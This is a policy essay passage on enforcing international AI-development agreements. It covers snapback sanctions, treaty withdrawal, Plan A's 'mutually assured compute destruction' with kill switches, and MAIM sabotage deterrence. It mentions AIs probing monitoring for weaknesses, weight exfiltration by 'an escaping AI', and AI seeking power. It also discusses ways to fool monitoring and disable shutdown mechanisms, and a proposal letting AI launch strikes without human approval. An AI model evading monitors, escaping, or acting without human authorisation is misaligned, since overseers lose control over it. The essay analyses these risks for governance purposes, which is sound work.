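Only the first two responses removed the weapons or the plant. In both cases, one government felt directly threatened and could act with its own forces. The slower responses mostly needed agreement among governments with different interests. These few famous cases aren't a fair sample, but they show that governments can act within weeks and often take years.

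The JCPOA had a procedure that was meant to make the decision easier. If a participating government told the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return.

Iran first exceeded the nuclear deal's limits in July 2019, but Britain, France and Germany did not start the "snapback" of UN sanctions until August 2025, partly because they hoped to revive the deal. The sanctions returned 30 days later, as planned. An AI agreement could copy the snapback with a much shorter deadline, but a government would still have to be willing to start it.

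### Leaving an agreement lawfully

A state can also break out without violating the agreement, by withdrawing from it first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, after expelling the IAEA's inspectors, it said it was leaving immediately because only that one day of notice remained.

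A notice period gives other governments more time only if the departing state respects the limits and keeps admitting inspectors until the period ends. Those governments then have the notice period plus the breakout time. With three months' notice, the follower in Gan's main example would need 15 months from announcing its withdrawal to overtake the leader, instead of 12.

Under a capability-triggered halt, the notice period for withdrawal could provide nearly all the warning, because a state with ten million chips could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in under three days. If it gave three months' notice and kept its word, other governments would have three months to respond. If it withdrew as North Korea did, they might have only those three days, plus the time it needed to prepare the run.

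MIRI's draft treaty asks a withdrawing state for a year's notice and requires it to give up its large clusters. Without a similar rule, a state leaving a capability-triggered halt would keep all the chips and models it had lawfully built. Other governments would not need to confirm that it had left, because it would have announced its departure. But they might find it harder to justify sanctions or an attack against a state for exercising its treaty right to leave.

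An agreement could also collapse over something unrelated to AI. *Introducing Plan A* notes that tensions over Ukraine led to the suspension of New START. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a Plan A co-author puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is about to, at around 20%. The co-author considers a breakdown of the deal the bigger danger, with a roughly 50% chance within ten years.

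### How Plan A would destroy the chips

Plan A's response to a breakdown of the deal is "mutually assured compute destruction" (MACD), which would let the United States and China destroy the data centres built under it. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country, so either government could shut down the other's chips by stopping the messages.

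Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the new data centres would also have kill switches that both governments could use. Their locations would serve as a backup if someone had secretly disabled the switches. China could easily seize the American sites in Mongolia, so the Americans would wreck their own chips before the Chinese arrived. The Chinese would do the same at their sites in Canada, which the United States could easily seize.

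*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that sites farther from the rival would be more dangerous. The two countries might fight over the sites, or an owner might manage to defend its chips and keep racing. A distant rival might also decide that destroying the chips was too much trouble.

Each country would keep an agreed reserve of chips in "cold storage", based on what it had before the deal. Destroying the rest would therefore return the world's computing power to roughly its earlier level, but everyone would still have the newer methods, and probably copies of the newer models.

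*AI 2040* forecasts that, without a slowdown, AI would take about two months to get from the level of top human experts to superintelligence. A rough calculation using Kokotajlo's guess about chips and research suggests that a hundredfold increase in chips would cut this to about six days. Destroying the extra chips would restore roughly the original two months, but among the historical responses in the table, only the one over Cuba took less time than that.

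Kokotajlo calls MACD a fail-safe and says Plan A could work without it, at greater risk. If the deal broke down without MACD in place, frightened governments might still fire missiles at each other's data centres, which could start a world war. Kill switches and exposed sites would let them destroy the chips with less violence.

The host countries, Canada and Mongolia, might not cooperate. Canada would be agreeing to host Chinese property that American forces were expected to seize in a crisis. Friedman complains that the plan treats both countries as convenient locations rather than sovereign states, and doubts that making data centres vulnerable would necessarily make the arrangement stable.

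### Whether the response would be fast enough

Davidson, who wrote the Forethought critique, thinks that even detecting a violation within a few days could be too slow. A violator could tamper with the monitoring equipment, start an intelligence explosion in secret, and keep copying its latest weights and methods somewhere safe. If the other country then destroyed the data centres, the violator would still be ahead when both sides began to rebuild.

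By then, a violator might also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests that AI systems worldwide should refuse to do this, but admits the rule would be tricky because the people improving the monitoring also need to find its weaknesses.

Plan A's foreign auditors, slow network connections and searches for storage devices would make secret copying difficult. These measures should work better against a thief or an escaping AI than against a government willing to overpower the auditors, though a government that did so could not keep it secret.

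The evidence could be much less clear if the violator left the auditors in place. In a discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic points out that the United States and Russia can detect each other's missile launches by radar, and both know it. The critic compares judging whether an AI violation has occurred to relying on a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, to decide whether missiles had been launched.

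Governments could avoid some of this argument by agreeing to treat any loss of inspection as the signal to act. They can see that someone has expelled the auditors even if they don't know what the chips are running. But monitoring equipment also fails by accident, so they would need a quick way to restore it before anyone destroyed a data centre. The rule would also miss a violator that had learned to fool the equipment.

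Destroying the chips might take too long as well. A violator could disable the shutdown mechanism in advance, disrupt the other side's military operations and drop troops by air to defend the data centres. Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres, and even from the region around the host country.

The arrangement becomes harder once another power can start its own intelligence explosion. If Europe caught up, the United States might be able to destroy only some of Europe's data centres and would have to trust China to destroy the others. China and Europe could also break the deal together.

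### Whether a government would choose to destroy the chips

Davidson worries most that governments would be able to use MACD but decide not to. Fear of retaliation stops countries from launching nuclear attacks, but under MACD it could stop a country from responding to a violation, because the violator would destroy that country's data centres in return.

If the United States broke the deal in 2040, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and race. Under Plan A, China would have 20% of the world's computing power that year and the United States 35%. If both had only their cold-storage reserves left, China would have 8% of the remaining computing power and the United States 80%.

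China's computing power would therefore fall from more than half of its rival's to a tenth. On Gan's assumption about chips and research, Chinese research would slow from about three quarters of the American pace to about a third. Destroying the chips would give China more time to negotiate or to sabotage the American project, but would make China less able to win a race.

If China broke the deal, the United States would have the opposite incentive, because destroying the chips would increase the American advantage. The American threat is therefore easier to believe than China's, although both countries would suffer enormous economic damage.

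The rival would have to destroy a violator's chip factories and billions of robots as well as its data centres, because the factories and robots could soon replace the lost chips. Plan A would put the factories and robots in special zones that the rival could easily attack. By the late 2030s, they would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of the economy.

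A government's choice would depend partly on how dangerous it thought a race would be. A leader might expect a 10% chance of catastrophe from a race but have to give up most of the economy to prevent it. That leader may judge the sacrifice too great, unless they give special weight to human survival or fear what a victorious rival would do. Kokotajlo thinks people would most likely lose control of AI in a race, which makes the sacrifice much easier to justify.

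In Gan's model, a leader who greatly fears a race will not carry out the threat to restart. MACD has an advantage here, because under it the same fear is a reason to destroy the chips. But that fear would have to last for years, through changes of president and public opinion.

In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo says that governments would use MACD only as a last resort, when they were afraid that the other side would build superintelligence and attack them. That is plausible in an open conflict but less convincing in the early days of an ambiguous violation, when leaders could easily spend the available time arguing about whether to be afraid.

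As a fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human. This would remove the delay and any doubt about political will. But a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy, and the doubts about what counts as evidence make false alarms hard to rule out. People would also have to trust AI with a large attack before they had established that advanced AI was safe.

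A government might also destroy the chips for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic imagines China doing so because its economy depended less on AI chips than America's. China might also refuse to sign because an unstable American president could order the chips destroyed. Leaders considering the deal would have to weigh an uncertain danger from AI against the certainty of giving their main rival this power.

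### Sabotage without a treaty

Rival governments could also threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects without a formal agreement. A 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) holds that such threats could keep any one country from using AI to dominate the others. To make this deterrence more stable, governments would tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let outsiders see some of what happens inside them.

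Kokotajlo describes a similar range of measures the United States might use against China without a deal, from strict export controls to cyberattacks to physical strikes.

Sabotage could be quick because a government can prepare it in advance and act alone. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that deterrence needs clear red lines that rivals can monitor, such as a ban on training a model with a certain level of skill at cyberattacks. The threatening country must also be able and willing to carry out the attack, for example by corrupting a training run. AI projects would need enough security to keep models from terrorists and criminals, but not so much that rival governments could not monitor and sabotage them.

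One successful attack might not be enough to stop a project. The target could repair the damage and improve its security, so the attacker would have to find another way in. Barnett and Scher include the viability of repeated sabotage among their research questions. If each attack delayed a project by less time than the next one took to prepare, the project would eventually finish.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A leader who did not understand the threat or take it seriously could cross a red line and start a conflict that nobody wanted. Escalation also becomes likely if rivals keep threatening each other for years. The paper still does not advise governments to give up on deterrence, because an AI race would also make escalation more likely.

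A long stand-off could also make the AI more dangerous. According to the same paper, countries would want systems that strongly favoured their own side and policed their rivals, and building such systems might encourage AI to seek power.

### Time and evidence under each kind of agreement

The table shows the response window left after subtracting each of three of the historical delays from the breakout times in earlier examples. The sanctions column is optimistic, since the 2006 sanctions did not stop Iran's enrichment.

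| Situation | Breakout time | Window if the response takes 2 weeks (Cuba) | Window if it takes 6 months (Syria) | Window if it takes 52 months (Iran sanctions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert project with 1% of the leader's chips, under a compute freeze | 51 months | 50 months | 45 months | none |
| Gan's follower, on the first day of a pause | 12 months | 11.5 months | 6 months | none |
| Gan's follower, after two years of growing compute | 5.7 months | 5.2 months | none | none |
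| State with ten million chips, final run only | 3 days | none | none | none |

A strict compute cap could keep a covert project near the top of the table. Governments would then have time for an investigation and some failed diplomacy, although even four years might not be enough for a process as slow as the one over Iran. A capability-triggered halt could leave the project near the bottom of the table, where only a response prepared in advance would work.

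However, the early evidence under a cap would often be weak. A building with 1,000 unregistered chips might belong to a covert project, or to a company that had bought smuggled hardware to serve ordinary customers. MIRI's draft would settle the legal question by letting governments presume the worst, but a president would still have to persuade allies and the public that a few racks of computers justified a confrontation. Russia denied for years that its cruise missile violated the INF Treaty, and a government accused of hiding chips could do the same.

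Governments that waited for proof could use up the time the cap was supposed to give them. They would do better to start with measures that are easier to justify on weak evidence, such as demanding access to the suspected site within days and stopping chip sales if the suspected state refused. They could keep sanctions and sabotage for a state that continued to block inspectors. A mistaken demand for access would do little harm compared with a mistaken air strike, which could start a war.

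Under a capability-triggered halt, governments would have much better evidence of danger. Official tests would already have shown that a model had reached the trigger, so anyone who continued training would be taking a known risk. This should make governments more willing to act. But the violator would also know from the tests how close it was to a very powerful technology, which might make it more determined to continue.

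If a government openly breached a compute cap, other governments would have no doubt about the violation, but the breach could still be urgent, because a government that expelled the inspectors could use its data centres at once. A cap that leaves most chips in place therefore also needs a response that works within days, even if a covert project would take years.
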